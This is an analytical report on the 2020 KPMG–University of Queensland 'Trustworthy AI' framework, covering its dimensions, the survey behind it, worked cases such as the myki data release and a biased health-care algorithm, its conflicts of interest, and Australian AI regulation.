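# Caitlin Curtis and the KPMG–University of Queensland framework for trustworthy AI (2020)

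## What is the 2020 report, and what was Caitlin Curtis's part in it?

In November 2020 the University of Queensland (UQ) and KPMG Australia, part of the KPMG network of accounting and consulting firms, published *Achieving Trustworthy AI* (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020), a guide for organisations that build, buy or run artificial intelligence (AI). It sets out what an organisation should do if it wants its AI systems to deserve trust. The UQ authors were Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who studies trust in organisations, and Caitlin Curtis, a research fellow with a background in genomics. Their co-authors, Rossana Bianchi, Ali Akbari and Rita Fentener van Vlissingen, worked at KPMG.

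The guide centres on a "Trustworthy AI Model", a framework with six dimensions (organisational alignment, data, algorithms, security, legal and ethics) that contain 22 elements. It is meant for executives, their staff in law, risk, data and personnel, and engineers. In her foreword, Alison Kitchen, then chairman of KPMG Australia, posed the guiding question of how an organisation can get AI systems that people can trust.

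In 2020, Gillespie and colleagues noted that more than 80 published reports had already set out principles for ethical AI. These largely agreed that AI should avoid harm, be fair, be explainable, let people challenge its decisions, stay under human control, and share its benefits. But such guidelines usually amount to self-governance and depend on organisations choosing to do the right thing. A bank that signs up to "fairness" still has to decide who tests a lending system for bias, at what stage, and who can stop its release. In their summary of the report for a public policy library, the University of Queensland and KPMG described many organisations as still at an early stage of working such things out.

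Gillespie and colleagues pointed to past failures in the use of automated tools. Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, had used an automated scheme called robodebt to calculate and recover supposed overpayments, and the scheme's errors harmed citizens and led to a class action. American courts had used COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, despite doubts about its accuracy and racial bias. Gillespie and colleagues traced the wider problem to four features of AI: its outputs can be hard to explain, it can reproduce bias in its training data, it needs a lot of data about people, and its capacity to learn raises doubts about human control.

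### Trust and trustworthiness

The report defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for instance by giving it personal data or relying on its decision. Trustworthiness is what gives people good reason to accept that vulnerability. The framework divides it into ability (the system performs reliably and accurately), humanity (its designers aim to benefit the people it affects, and at least to avoid harming them) and integrity (it complies with accepted ethical principles, human rights and the law).

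This scheme comes from management theory. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) set out to explain why one person at work trusts another. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, staff can predict his reaction, so they keep bad news from him. Mayer and colleagues drew on earlier research to identify three qualities that make a person seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. A person can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a mentor may be skilled and honest but feel no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake.

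This theory has to be adapted before it can apply to software. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to a party whom others see as acting "with volition", and a program that scores loan applications has no good or ill will towards anyone. In *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues allowed trust in any "entity", including an AI system, and drew on research into trust in technology, where the relevant expectations concern whether a thing is functional, reliable and helpful. The 2020 framework instead ties trust to expectations of the people who develop and deploy a system as well as of the system itself, so humanity becomes largely a judgement about an organisation's intentions and conduct.

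The framework also changed the definition of integrity. For Mayer and colleagues, integrity depended on whether the person doing the trusting found the other's principles acceptable. The framework instead uses "commonly accepted" principles and applicable law. A compliance department can check this standard more easily, but it gives less weight to customers who reject those principles.

A system's perceived trustworthiness can also differ from its actual trustworthiness. The 1995 theory is about perceptions, whereas a guide to practice has to be about the real qualities of systems. Lockey and colleagues held that trust without good reasons is only hope or blind faith, and they cited research in which explanations led users to trust a system more than its capabilities warranted.

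KPMG's *Trustworthy by design* (2019) links the 1995 theory to the AI framework. Gillespie and Fentener van Vlissingen wrote this guide to organisational trust for boards and senior executives. They cited Mayer and colleagues, relabelled benevolence as humanity, and advised companies to build the three qualities into six parts of the organisation: purpose and strategy, culture, leadership, governance, systems, and products and operations. The guide drew on Gillespie's case studies of companies recovering from scandals, including Siemens, Toyota and the BBC. One page near the end covered AI, advising leaders to involve customers in designing it, test for unintended consequences and make their ethical position public. The 2020 report in effect expands that page into a full guide, and its dimension of organisational alignment includes much of the 2019 list of organisational parts.

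### The survey behind it

A month before the framework appeared, the same partnership released a national survey, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020). The researchers questioned 2,575 Australians from a research panel between 24 June and 21 July 2020. The sample matched the population on gender, age and state, and closely on income. For some questions, the researchers randomly assigned people to answer about AI in general or one of four uses: medical diagnosis, personnel decisions, predictive policing and personal investment.

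The framework's authors lean on this survey throughout. Seven of their 33 endnotes lead to it, and its figures stand beside the advice in most chapters. For AI in general the main answers were these, in per cent:

| Question | Willing or agree | Neutral | Unwilling or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 31 | 30 | 39 |
| Willing to rely on their output | 31 | 29 | 40 |
| Willing to share information with them | 28 | 27 | 45 |
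| AI systems have ability (reliable, accurate output) | 56 | 29 | 15 |
| AI systems have integrity and humanity | 33 | 35 | 32 |

The framework report's claim that 67 per cent of Australians are "unconvinced" that AI operates with integrity and humanity comes from the last row. The figure is correct, but it combines neutral and negative answers, and slightly more people agreed than disagreed. The survey also measured integrity and humanity on a single scale, so it cannot show which of these qualities people doubted, although the framework treats them as separate. The gap between this measure and ability nearly closed when respondents judged a specific use instead of AI in general, with 44 per cent agreeing about ability and 42 per cent about integrity and humanity.

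The finding that 96 per cent of Australians expect regulation needs similar care. Respondents could select multiple regulators, and 4 per cent selected "regulation is not needed". The 96 per cent is everyone else, including anyone who wanted industry to regulate itself. The 66 per cent who wanted government regulation is a firmer figure.

The factors associated with trust matter more for the framework. Lockey and colleagues used path analysis, which estimates how strongly some answers predict others along paths the researchers specify. The belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient predicted trust most strongly, with a coefficient of 0.50, followed by uncertainty about AI's effects on society (−0.20), beliefs about jobs (0.17) and familiarity with AI (0.13). All the answers came from one survey at one time, so the direction of influence is an assumption. People may think the law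 is adequate because they already trust AI. If the researchers have the direction right, the result is awkward for a guide addressed to organisations, because the strongest influence on trust comes from parliaments and regulators, and a company can at best comply with the law and lobby for it.

Lockey and colleagues also asked about 40 practices, grouped under eight principles that they adapted mainly from European Commission and Australian guidelines. Between 83 and 91 per cent of people rated each principle as highly important for their trust. Between 71 and 80 per cent said they would be more willing to use an AI system if it came with some form of assurance, meaning a check or commitment such as an independent ethics review, a code of conduct or a certificate. These results show public support for the kind of practices the framework recommends. But people rated all the principles so highly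 that the ratings don't help an organisation decide what to do first, and people who say a certificate would make a difference may not behave differently when they see one.

The date also matters because in mid-2020 only 51 per cent of respondents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of Australians were by then using it regularly.

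### How the authors made the framework, and who had a stake in it

The framework rests on interviews and published sources. The acknowledgements name 18 interviewees without affiliations, but job titles elsewhere in the report and in the 2019 guide place at least 11 of them at KPMG, including Kitchen herself. The report has no methods section, and the authors do not say how they chose the interviewees, what they asked, or how the answers became six dimensions and 22 elements. They also do not report trying the framework out in an organisation, or comparing organisations that follow its advice with others that do not. It is best read as the considered judgement of experienced people, most of them from one firm, supported by a survey and existing literature.

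The endnotes also contain a mistake. The statement that the 80-odd reports converge on common principles cites KPMG's own 2019 guide, which did not review them. A well-known academic review of AI ethics guidelines is cited one sentence too early, after a remark about vulnerable people. Both sources are real and relevant, and the mistake looks like a numbering error.

KPMG had commercial reasons to want such a framework, because it was in a position to sell the work the framework recommended. It advises organisations on adopting and governing AI, and was still promoting that service in *Trusted AI governance* (2024). The framework's recommendations include independent assurance of AI systems, and KPMG has a large audit and assurance practice. The authors interviewed and quoted the head of that practice on the usefulness of AI. The 2020 report closes with contact details for eight KPMG staff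 and one academic. Two of the eight, Willis and Stone, were also interviewees, and they recommended the report to KPMG's readers as practical help. KPMG's commercial interest doesn't make the advice bad, and much of it is close to the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, which the authors cite.

The university's side was not fully independent of the firm either. UQ Business School announced that it had set up a Chair in Organisational Trust with KPMG Australia and that Gillespie would be its first holder. According to the school's *Trust issues* (2021), the partners formalised the arrangement in 2019 and then began joint projects. KPMG money also supported the team's later global study, whose summary, University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, lists a "KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust grant" among its funding. The 2020 report prints the name of the chair beside Gillespie's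 but has no separate statement of interests.

In the 2020 survey, 24 per cent of Australians had high confidence in commercial organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 55 per cent for universities and research institutions. Lockey and colleagues suggested that companies might therefore work with more trusted bodies such as universities, as KPMG was doing with the University of Queensland.

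### Curtis's part

Curtis earned a doctorate at the University of South Florida. Her University of Queensland (UQ) profile page, *Dr Caitlin Curtis*, says that she began in genomics, gained experience in policy and science communication, and then turned to the social effects of new technology, particularly genetic technology and AI. She has been a research fellow at UQ's Centre for Policy Futures and a lecturer in its Business School, where she created a course on responsible AI. Her interests in genetic technology and AI overlap in her publications. UQ's list of her work includes a co-authored technical paper on analysing genomes held in different places while preserving privacy, and an article for the general public on police use of DNA to infer a suspect's appearance and ancestry. It also includes two later pieces on AI governance, a 2022 article with Gillespie and Steven Lockey and a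 2024 submission to an Australian Senate committee that she wrote alone.

Her contribution to the framework is less clear, because the report does not assign any chapter, element or recommendation to a particular author. She is listed second of the five authors, and she co-wrote the survey with two others. But Kitchen's foreword describes the report as led by KPMG and Gillespie, and Curtis is the only one of the five whom the report does not list as a contact. Her work on genetic privacy suggests that she may have written the pages on re-identification, the risk that someone will match supposedly anonymous records to named people, but that is a guess.

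## What does the framework tell an organisation to do?

The framework has the three qualities of trustworthy AI at its centre: ability, humanity and integrity. Six dimensions surround them and contain the 22 elements. Gillespie and colleagues describe good practice for each element in a sentence or two. They then give each dimension a chapter with lists of recommended steps, which they call "key considerations". Of the 72 steps, 22 concern organisational alignment. The advice covers systems an organisation buys as well as those it builds, from design to daily use.

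| Dimension | Element | Good practice, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational alignment | Strategy and purpose | AI systems fit the organisation's strategy, purpose and values |
| | Operating model | Staffing, processes and policies support the AI strategy |
| | People and culture | The organisation has the skills, diversity and culture it needs |
| | Accountability, governance and risk | Staff know who is responsible for a system at each stage |
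| Data | Quality | Data is complete and consistent enough to give accurate output |
| | Traceability | Records show where data came from and how it has changed |
| Algorithms | Transparency | Documentation explains how the system reaches its output |
| | Performance | Tests before release show that the system works as intended |
| | Robustness | The system keeps working when conditions change |
| | Reproducibility | Records let staff repeat earlier results |
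| Security | Information security | Data stays confidential, intact and available |
| | Adversarial attacks | Defences identify and prevent attempts to manipulate the system |
| | Re-identification | The organisation manages the risk of someone putting names to anonymous records |
| Legal | AI regulations | The organisation follows binding and voluntary rules and tracks changes |
| | Data privacy | Use of data meets the law and people's ethical expectations |
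| | Business conduct | AI systems comply with rules on business conduct |
| Ethics | Do no harm | The organisation assesses and reduces harm before and during use |
| | Fairness | Regular monitoring checks outcomes for unfair bias |
| | Shared benefits | Customers, employees and users benefit as well as the organisation |
| | Explainability | All kinds of people can understand what the system does and why |
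| | Contestability | Anyone affected can ask a human to review an outcome |
| | Human oversight | People who understand the system keep control of it |

### Organisational alignment

Most of the steps in this dimension are for managers. They should write a strategy for AI that fits the organisation's existing purpose, and make sure non-technical staff understand it. They should involve a varied group of customers in design and testing before release, and support employees who raise concerns about a product. Gillespie and colleagues warn that the usual IT management processes are often inadequate for AI, which needs continuous monitoring and sign-off from several departments. They also want a backup ready in case an automated process fails.

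Under people and culture, Curtis and her co-authors advise organisations to tie performance targets and pay to the right behaviour. A manager whose bonus depends only on launching a system by June has a reason to ignore a bad test result in May.

Accountability has nine key considerations, more than any other element. One is to score each project's risk to the business and to the people it affects at the start, and base the level of oversight on the score. Another is to record who is allowed to make key decisions about a system and who actually makes them. If a new algorithm could affect many people, the organisation should consider releasing it in stages, to study its effects on a few people before extending it to the rest. For critical systems that pose high risks to people, the organisation should consult the affected communities, starting with the most vulnerable.

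The report's example of good oversight is Mastercard's AI governance council, which approves high-risk uses of AI. Gillespie and colleagues write that senior executives chair it together with data scientists and people from several business teams. *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era* (Işık, 2023) describes a smaller body of four executives, responsible for privacy, data, security and AI. They meet when needed and bring in others for particular cases, such as the head of personnel when the company is considering a tool to assess job applications. The membership may have changed after 2020, but the report's description is imprecise at best.

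The council's reviews have affected Mastercard's acquisitions. Işık reports that the company bought a business that used AI to resolve payment disputes, then decided not to merge the business's data with its own, in case other systems used the combined data to identify consumers. Mastercard also abandoned some purchases of start-ups because of governance concerns. Işık does not name the businesses, and the public accounts are mostly favourable. Hyman, a communications director at Mastercard, says in *Driving responsible AI* (2023) that the council began in about 2018.

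Mastercard also assesses risk when deciding whether to buy an AI system. The CFO's *How Mastercard’s finance engine operationalized AI governance* (2026) lists some of the factors, including the origin and quality of the data, the potential for bias, and whether the system can make financial decisions by itself.

### Data and algorithms

Gillespie and colleagues recommend that an organisation check data quality with statistical tests of whether the data is sufficient and represents the right people. They also recommend making data traceable by keeping an original copy, noting its source and permissions, and recording every later change. The report gives an example from New South Wales, where a watchdog had serious concerns that a police scheme for monitoring repeat offenders could disproportionately target Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children. A system trained on the scheme's records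 could have learned to do the same, and developers who knew where the records came from could have noticed the problem.

The algorithm chapter distinguishes performance, robustness and reproducibility. Suppose a bank uses AI to predict which borrowers will default. To check performance, it chooses a measure of accuracy, sets a target that reflects the stakes, and tests the system before launch. To maintain robustness, it keeps testing after launch, because a recession may change who defaults, and it has a fallback, such as passing applications to staff. For reproducibility, it saves the code, training data, settings and trained system. If a customer disputes a refusal two years later, staff can run the same version and get the same result, although this doesn't show that the result was right.

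Transparency, the remaining element, requires an organisation to explain the algorithm's logic clearly, without too much technical detail. The organisation should also make every step visible, including any done by hand, from collecting the data to producing the outcome.

The chapter's example of failure is a risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Gillespie and colleagues attribute its racial bias to a "complex suite of intertwined issues" and write that the resulting discrimination affected millions of African Americans. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found a simpler cause. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they were. Black patients got lower scores because health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.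 The "millions" in the study refers to all patients affected by the algorithm, not only Black patients.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients whose scores were in the 97th percentile or above qualified automatically for the extra-care programme, and doctors advised on those between the 55th and 96th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically, and the researchers calculated that without the bias the figure would have been 46.5 per cent.

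This case is useful for applying the performance element because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. It could have passed an accuracy test while treating Black patients unfairly. Gillespie and colleagues do tell developers to choose the right metrics and to run special tests for bias. A test comparing how ill Black and white patients were at the same score would have exposed the problem.

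The algorithm's maker confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The maker and the researchers then combined predictions of cost with predictions of chronic illness, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, but the national data make it unlikely that the bias was confined to that centre.

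### Security

The steps for information security are standard ones: encrypt data, restrict access, keep backups and delete sensitive data when it is no longer necessary.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system go wrong. Attackers may disguise an input to fool a finished system, as researchers did in 2019 when they got an AI antivirus program to accept malicious software as safe. Attackers may also corrupt the data a system learns from. Gillespie and colleagues therefore advise organisations to limit access to training data, check it again before use, and filter anything that comes from the public. They also point out that security can conflict with transparency, since attackers can use whatever they learn about a system's design.

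Their main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and soon withdrew because it was posting offensive messages. They write that a group of users changed its behaviour by feeding it targeted material. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay's first 24 hours online, but it did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016). The statement therefore does not establish that Tay learned the behaviour from its attackers.

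Microsoft installed filters, ran studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested its chatbot Tay before opening it to a wider public. These precautions resemble several of the framework's steps, but they were not enough to protect Tay from hostile users. The framework's six key considerations on attacks do not include having people try to break a system before its release.

The example for re-identification needs more correction. Gillespie and colleagues write that myki, the travel card used in the Australian state of Victoria, shared anonymised data without realising that someone could combine it with social media to identify passengers. They cite a news story, although the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, had published its own findings over a year earlier in *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019).

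According to the regulator, Public Transport Victoria gave the data to the organisers of a data-science competition in July 2018. The data covered 15.1 million cards over three years, with 1.8 billion records of passengers starting or ending a trip. The agency had replaced the card numbers but left the times accurate to the second, and the organisers put the data online with no restrictions on its use. In its privacy assessment, the agency acknowledged that someone might recognise a card from its pattern of travel, but dismissed the risk because this would take "basically a travel diary".

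Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019) show in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* that much less information was enough to identify people. Two of them found their own cards, each from the times of two trips. They found an acquaintance from a single tram ride he had shared with one of them and a rough idea of where he lived. They used social media only to identify a member of the state parliament, by matching his tweets about trains to the records. Analysts working for the regulator found that two stops, with times to the nearest ten minutes, were enough to single out a card in 62 per cent of cases. Public Transport Victoria maintained that the data was not personal information, because identifying anyone required outside knowledge. The regulator disagreed and found that the agency had broken state privacy law.

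Gillespie and colleagues advise organisations to try to keep de-identified data away from people who have already seen parts of the identified data. An agency can't do this when it releases travel records publicly, because passengers with registered cards could look up their own recent trips online. Their advice to share as little personal data as possible, even after de-identification, is more applicable here. The regulator likewise concluded that detailed records of people's behaviour over time may be unsuitable for open release, however carefully an agency treats them.

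Federated learning trains AI without pooling such records. Each clinic keeps its data on its own computers, trains the system there, and shares only the resulting updates to the system. The report gives the example of Presagen, an Australian company that uses the technique for medical research, and says the data can "remain private and secure". This description may have come from the company, since the report thanks a Michelle Perugini for an interview and an M. Perugini of Presagen co-wrote the company's paper on the technique.

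That paper is more cautious. Nguyen, Dakka and colleagues (2022), most of them from Presagen, explain in *A novel decentralized federated learning approach* that existing methods typically send updates to a central server. This may break privacy law unless the updates are disguised well enough to stop anyone reconstructing the data. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a 2026 review of healthcare applications, also warns that shared updates can expose large parts of the training data. Federated learning reduces the need to move records, but an organisation still has to protect the updates.

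### Legal and ethics

In 2020 the authors expected new rules for AI and advised organisations to prepare for them. They recommended that staff from compliance, risk, data and technology work out together which existing laws apply at each stage of a system's life. They also advised organisations to try out voluntary guidance, such as the ethics framework the Australian government published in 2019, and to contribute to future policy.

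The organisation should assess a system's effects on privacy early enough to influence the design. It should also reconsider what it counts as personal data, because AI can create new information about people. A shop that infers a customer's illness from her purchases holds a sensitive fact that she never disclosed. The advice on business conduct is much thinner, with two key considerations: how the organisation's existing obligations affect its use of AI, and how its AI products may change the wider market.

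The ethics chapter defines six elements, some of which overlap with earlier ones. Explainability requires more than a transparent algorithm, because a customer may not understand documentation that satisfies an engineer. Contestability depends on explainability, since people can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the reason for it. It also requires a fair review by a human and, where appropriate, a remedy. "Do no harm" covers psychological and environmental harm as well as physical injury, and includes respect for people's autonomy and dignity. Human oversight means that people can decide how and when to use a system, and the overseers must know enough about AI to make informed decisions. Gillespie and colleagues recommend shared benefits partly because people are more likely to trust a system that benefits society than one that serves only its owner.

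The framework recommends that an organisation adopt a code of AI ethics and set up an internal or external ethics board. The organisation should also assess each system's likely impact, considering its purpose, complexity, safety and data management, and its effects on human rights, society and the environment. No international standard for such assessments existed in 2020. The framework also recommends regular reviews by an independent body that includes people the system affects, and certification against minimum standards of transparency, accountability and fairness.

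### Effort in proportion to risk

Gillespie and colleagues advise organisations to match their effort to the risk a system poses to people, mainly by using the upfront risk score. A program that sorts internal documents needs less scrutiny than one that helps decide who gets medical care, and the riskiest uses should get stricter and more frequent checks. Similarly, Mastercard staff escalate high-risk uses to the company's governance councils, according to The Asian Banker's *Mastercard embeds AI governance to support production grade financial systems*.

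It matters to score a project for its risk both to the business and to other people because the two risks can differ widely. A bank that wrongly refuses one loan loses very little, but the applicant may lose a home.

This approach depends heavily on the first rating, and the myki release shows what can happen when that rating is wrong. The first question on the privacy assessment form was about personal information, and anyone who concluded that there was none could skip the pages on privacy risks. A data scientist at Public Transport Victoria came to that conclusion and left those pages blank. The agency's governance and legal team then advised that privacy law did not apply. Nobody repeated the assessment when the release grew from one year of data to three, or when the agency added card types that marked out police officers and politicians. An organisation that follows the framework would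 need to monitor the system and also revisit its risk scores whenever the project changes.

### Shared responsibility

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that no single executive or department can make AI trustworthy. Many of the steps they recommend therefore bring different kinds of staff together. For instance, security specialists should work with machine-learning experts, and working groups on AI should include people from different departments and levels of seniority.

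The American health-care score shows why this could help. Predicting cost was technically reasonable, but seeing the problem required some knowledge of who gets treatment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may not have understood how unequal access would distort the score, while doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of past treatment. This is conjecture, but it plausibly explains how each group could miss the problem alone.

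Involving more people can also leave nobody in charge. Public Transport Victoria believed the state's Department of Premier and Cabinet was overseeing how the competition's organisers handled the myki data, while the department believed Public Transport Victoria had dealt with privacy. The department's only contract with the organisers covered sponsorship and did not require them to protect the data. The framework addresses this problem under accountability. Before releasing a system or dataset, an organisation should have a written record of who can approve the release and who did.

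## How well does it turn ethical principles into practice?

The framework uses its elements and the steps listed for them to turn principles into practice. These steps are much more specific for some elements than for others.

The framework's guidance on traceability is among its more practical. Gillespie and colleagues tell organisations to record the data's source, permissions and history of changes, as well as when they collected it, who owns it, what it is for and how long they may hold it. A data manager could turn this list into a form in an afternoon, and an auditor could later check whether anyone had filled it in.

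The six ethics elements have no such lists. Their chapter defines each one and offers four general processes for all of them: an ethics code and board, an impact assessment, oversight in proportion to risk, and independent assurance. For contestability, the goal of a fair human review is clear enough, but Gillespie and colleagues don't say who should carry out the review, whether that person can overturn the decision, or how long it may take. The nearest step, in the chapter on organisational alignment, is a channel for employees and customers to report risks, biases or weaknesses in a system, but someone whose loan application was rejected needs a way to reopen her own case.

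The framework's data chapter tells developers to check for unfair bias with "relevant statistical tests" and refers them to the ethics section, but that section doesn't name any. The Canadian government's impact assessment tool appears only in the endnotes, as the source for the advice on ethics boards.

Other guidance of the time had similar problems. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the review whose citation is misplaced in the framework, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found that guidelines around the world were converging on five principles but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to implement them. Morley, Floridi and colleagues also found a large gap between principles and practice in *From What to How* (2019). *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), published ten months before the framework, proposes a more direct method, in which internal auditors take the principles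 an organisation has declared, work out how a system could fail to meet them, and check it before release. To test contestability, auditors could submit trial appeals and see whether anyone answers.

### A constructed hiring example

To see why the missing detail matters, suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and an AI system draws up the shortlist.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
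| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 240 |
| Applicants on the shortlist | 300 | 180 |
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 240 | 144 |

One test of fairness compares only qualified applicants. The system shortlists 240 of the 400 qualified men and 144 of the 240 qualified women, which is 60 per cent of each group, so it passes. Another test compares all applicants. The system shortlists 30 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women, and 18 divided by 30 gives a selection ratio of 0.6. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a sign of possible discrimination, so the system fails this test.

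The results differ because more of the men were qualified. In each group, the system shortlists 60 per cent of the qualified people, and 80 per cent of those it shortlists are qualified. The number shortlisted is therefore the number qualified × 0.6 ÷ 0.8, for men and women alike. Since equal numbers of men and women applied, the selection ratio must equal the ratio of qualified women to qualified men, which is 240 ÷ 400, or 0.6. The company could raise it to 0.8 by adding 60 women to the shortlist. But if all 60 were qualified, the shortlist would include 85 per cent of qualified women and only 60 per cent of qualified men, so the system would fail the test it passed before.

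Which test to use depends partly on what "qualified" means. If it means holding a licence the job legally requires, there is a good case for comparing only qualified people. If it means resembling the people the company promoted in the past, the label may reflect old discrimination, as past spending did in the American health-care score. In that case, equal rates for "qualified" men and women would be weak evidence of fairness.

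Gillespie and colleagues want outcomes free of "unfair bias" and recommend special tests for it, but they don't say which test should decide. Two companies could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions, one releasing this system and the other withdrawing it. A guide for every industry can't reasonably prescribe a single test, but it could tell each organisation to choose one in advance, record why, and name who chose it. The framework comes close when it recommends setting performance targets before release, but it doesn't extend the advice to fairness.

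Mittelstadt (2019) anticipated this difficulty in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He described fairness as an "essentially contested" concept. People sincerely disagree about what it means, and their different views lead to different requirements for a system. Agreement on the principle therefore doesn't justify any particular requirement a developer derives from it, so the developer has to defend each step separately.

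Organisations face similar choices when two good aims conflict, and Gillespie and colleagues give two examples. Explaining how a system works helps attackers as well as customers, and removing detail from personal data protects people but makes the data less useful. They advise organisations to balance the first trade-off and "be conscious of" the second, but don't suggest how. In the myki case, an agency conscious of the privacy trade-off would still have had to decide how much risk to impose on passengers for the benefit of researchers. The conflict over transparency is easier to reduce, because an organisation can give a rejected applicant the reasons for her own result and show the full system only to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

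### The objection that this is self-regulation

The framework is also voluntary, so companies can ignore it. Mittelstadt's main argument was about this weakness in AI ethics generally. AI guidelines had borrowed principles that resembled those of medical ethics, but he argued that AI development lacks four things that support those principles in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a legal duty. They can learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history. Medicine has tested ways of applying principles, such as ethics committees. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise. Private AI developers owe their main duty to shareholders, and a developer who breaks a professional code can usually keep working.

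Mittelstadt cited research in which ethics codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. He argued that a company gives up nothing by signing a code, and that signing can improve its reputation and give governments a reason not to legislate.

The framework answers part of this criticism. Mittelstadt wanted AI ethics to address organisations and their business interests as well as individual professionals, and he called for documentation and independent audits. Gillespie and colleagues recommended both a year later, and their advice to tie pay to good conduct is a way to build ethics into a company's culture. But a company that adopts the framework and never sets up an ethics board faces no penalty. Australian evidence suggests that organisations often don't act on their good intentions. The National Artificial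 Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) cites a survey in which 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29 per cent had adopted the relevant practices.

Gillespie and colleagues acknowledged the problem of self-governance, and independent assurance is their strongest answer to it. How much this helps depends on who pays the reviewers. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, examined a draft of the EU's AI law as applied to public services. The draft let developers choose and pay the body that assessed them, which gave the assessor a reason to please them. A company that hires an accounting firm such as KPMG to review its AI creates the same incentive.

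Laux and colleagues also argued that trustworthiness takes continuing checks, communication and accountability, and they objected to treating it as a label that a system earns before it goes on sale. The framework does well here because it recommends monitoring a system for as long as it is in use. It does less well on their warning that people may trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved, even if that human has almost no influence on the result. The framework requires overseers to understand AI, but it has no step for checking how often they overrule it.

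### Curtis's later case for law and rights

Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey argued in a 2022 article that five conditions were combining into a "perfect storm" of AI risk. AI systems are powerful and often invisible, the public knows little about them, organisations are deploying them quickly, regulation is inadequate, and practice falls short of principles. These conditions make each other worse. In the five countries they surveyed, 75 per cent of people used social media but only 41 per cent knew that it involved AI. People who don't know that software was used to make a decision about them can't contest that decision, however good the appeals process is.

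The three argued that organisations have to act before the law requires it, because legislation rarely keeps up with technology and even good rules leave unusual cases unresolved. But they wrote that ethics frameworks can make it look as though someone is managing the risks of AI when often no one is, a criticism that applies to their own framework too. They did not think goodwill would be enough, and wanted governments to use "policy levers" that give companies a reason to change. Their main example was the EU's draft law, which would make developers show that their high-risk systems met its requirements before selling them in Europe. On this view, the framework is useful for preparing for regulation and supplementing it, but would not work well in place of it.

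Curtis went further in a document she wrote alone, *Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which proposed a "dual approach" of regulation and a statement of Australians' rights in relation to AI. She thought regulation alone might be fragmented and insufficient, and that naming a right helps people demand it. Her suggestions included freedom from undue surveillance and from manipulation by AI, control over one's own image, and a right to trustworthy information. Workers would have access to explanations of how AI systems make decisions about hiring, promotion and performance.

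Curtis's proposal would let a rejected applicant demand an explanation, whereas the framework leaves the company to decide whether to offer one. However, the submission is a sketch and doesn't specify who would enforce most of the rights. Even with a right to non-discriminatory hiring, someone would still have to choose between the two tests in the hiring example.

Australian policy at first stayed closer to the framework. In its response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) pointed to its National AI Plan of December 2025. That plan makes every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The government changed direction in July 2026. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes a move from voluntary to mandatory standards, with legislation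 expected early in 2027.

In November the government announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced systems. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that these companies will have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and notify the government of incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. These duties would bind the developer of a powerful AI model, but not an ordinary company that uses one to choose job applicants. Discrimination law already applies to that company, and the National Artificial Intelligence Centre notes that new privacy rules on transparency in some automated decisions take effect on 10 December 2026. The Attorney-General's Department lists AI safety at work among the government's priorities, but as a subject for a workplace forum, which falls short of the right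 to an explanation that Curtis proposed.

### Bought-in AI and agents

Most of the framework's examples are systems built for one task. Many companies now buy access to a general-purpose model, such as a large language model that can summarise a report, write code or rank job applications. If the vendor keeps the training data secret, the buyer can trace only what it adds, such as job descriptions, applications and instructions.

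The buyer also can't achieve reproducibility in the framework's sense, because it has neither the training data nor the trained model to save. It can record the version, the settings, and every input and output. These records would show what happened to a particular applicant, but if the vendor has since withdrawn that version, the company can't rerun the case. Fairness is easier to check. Both tests in the hiring example need only the shortlist and some facts about the applicants, so a company can apply them to a model whose workings it can't see.

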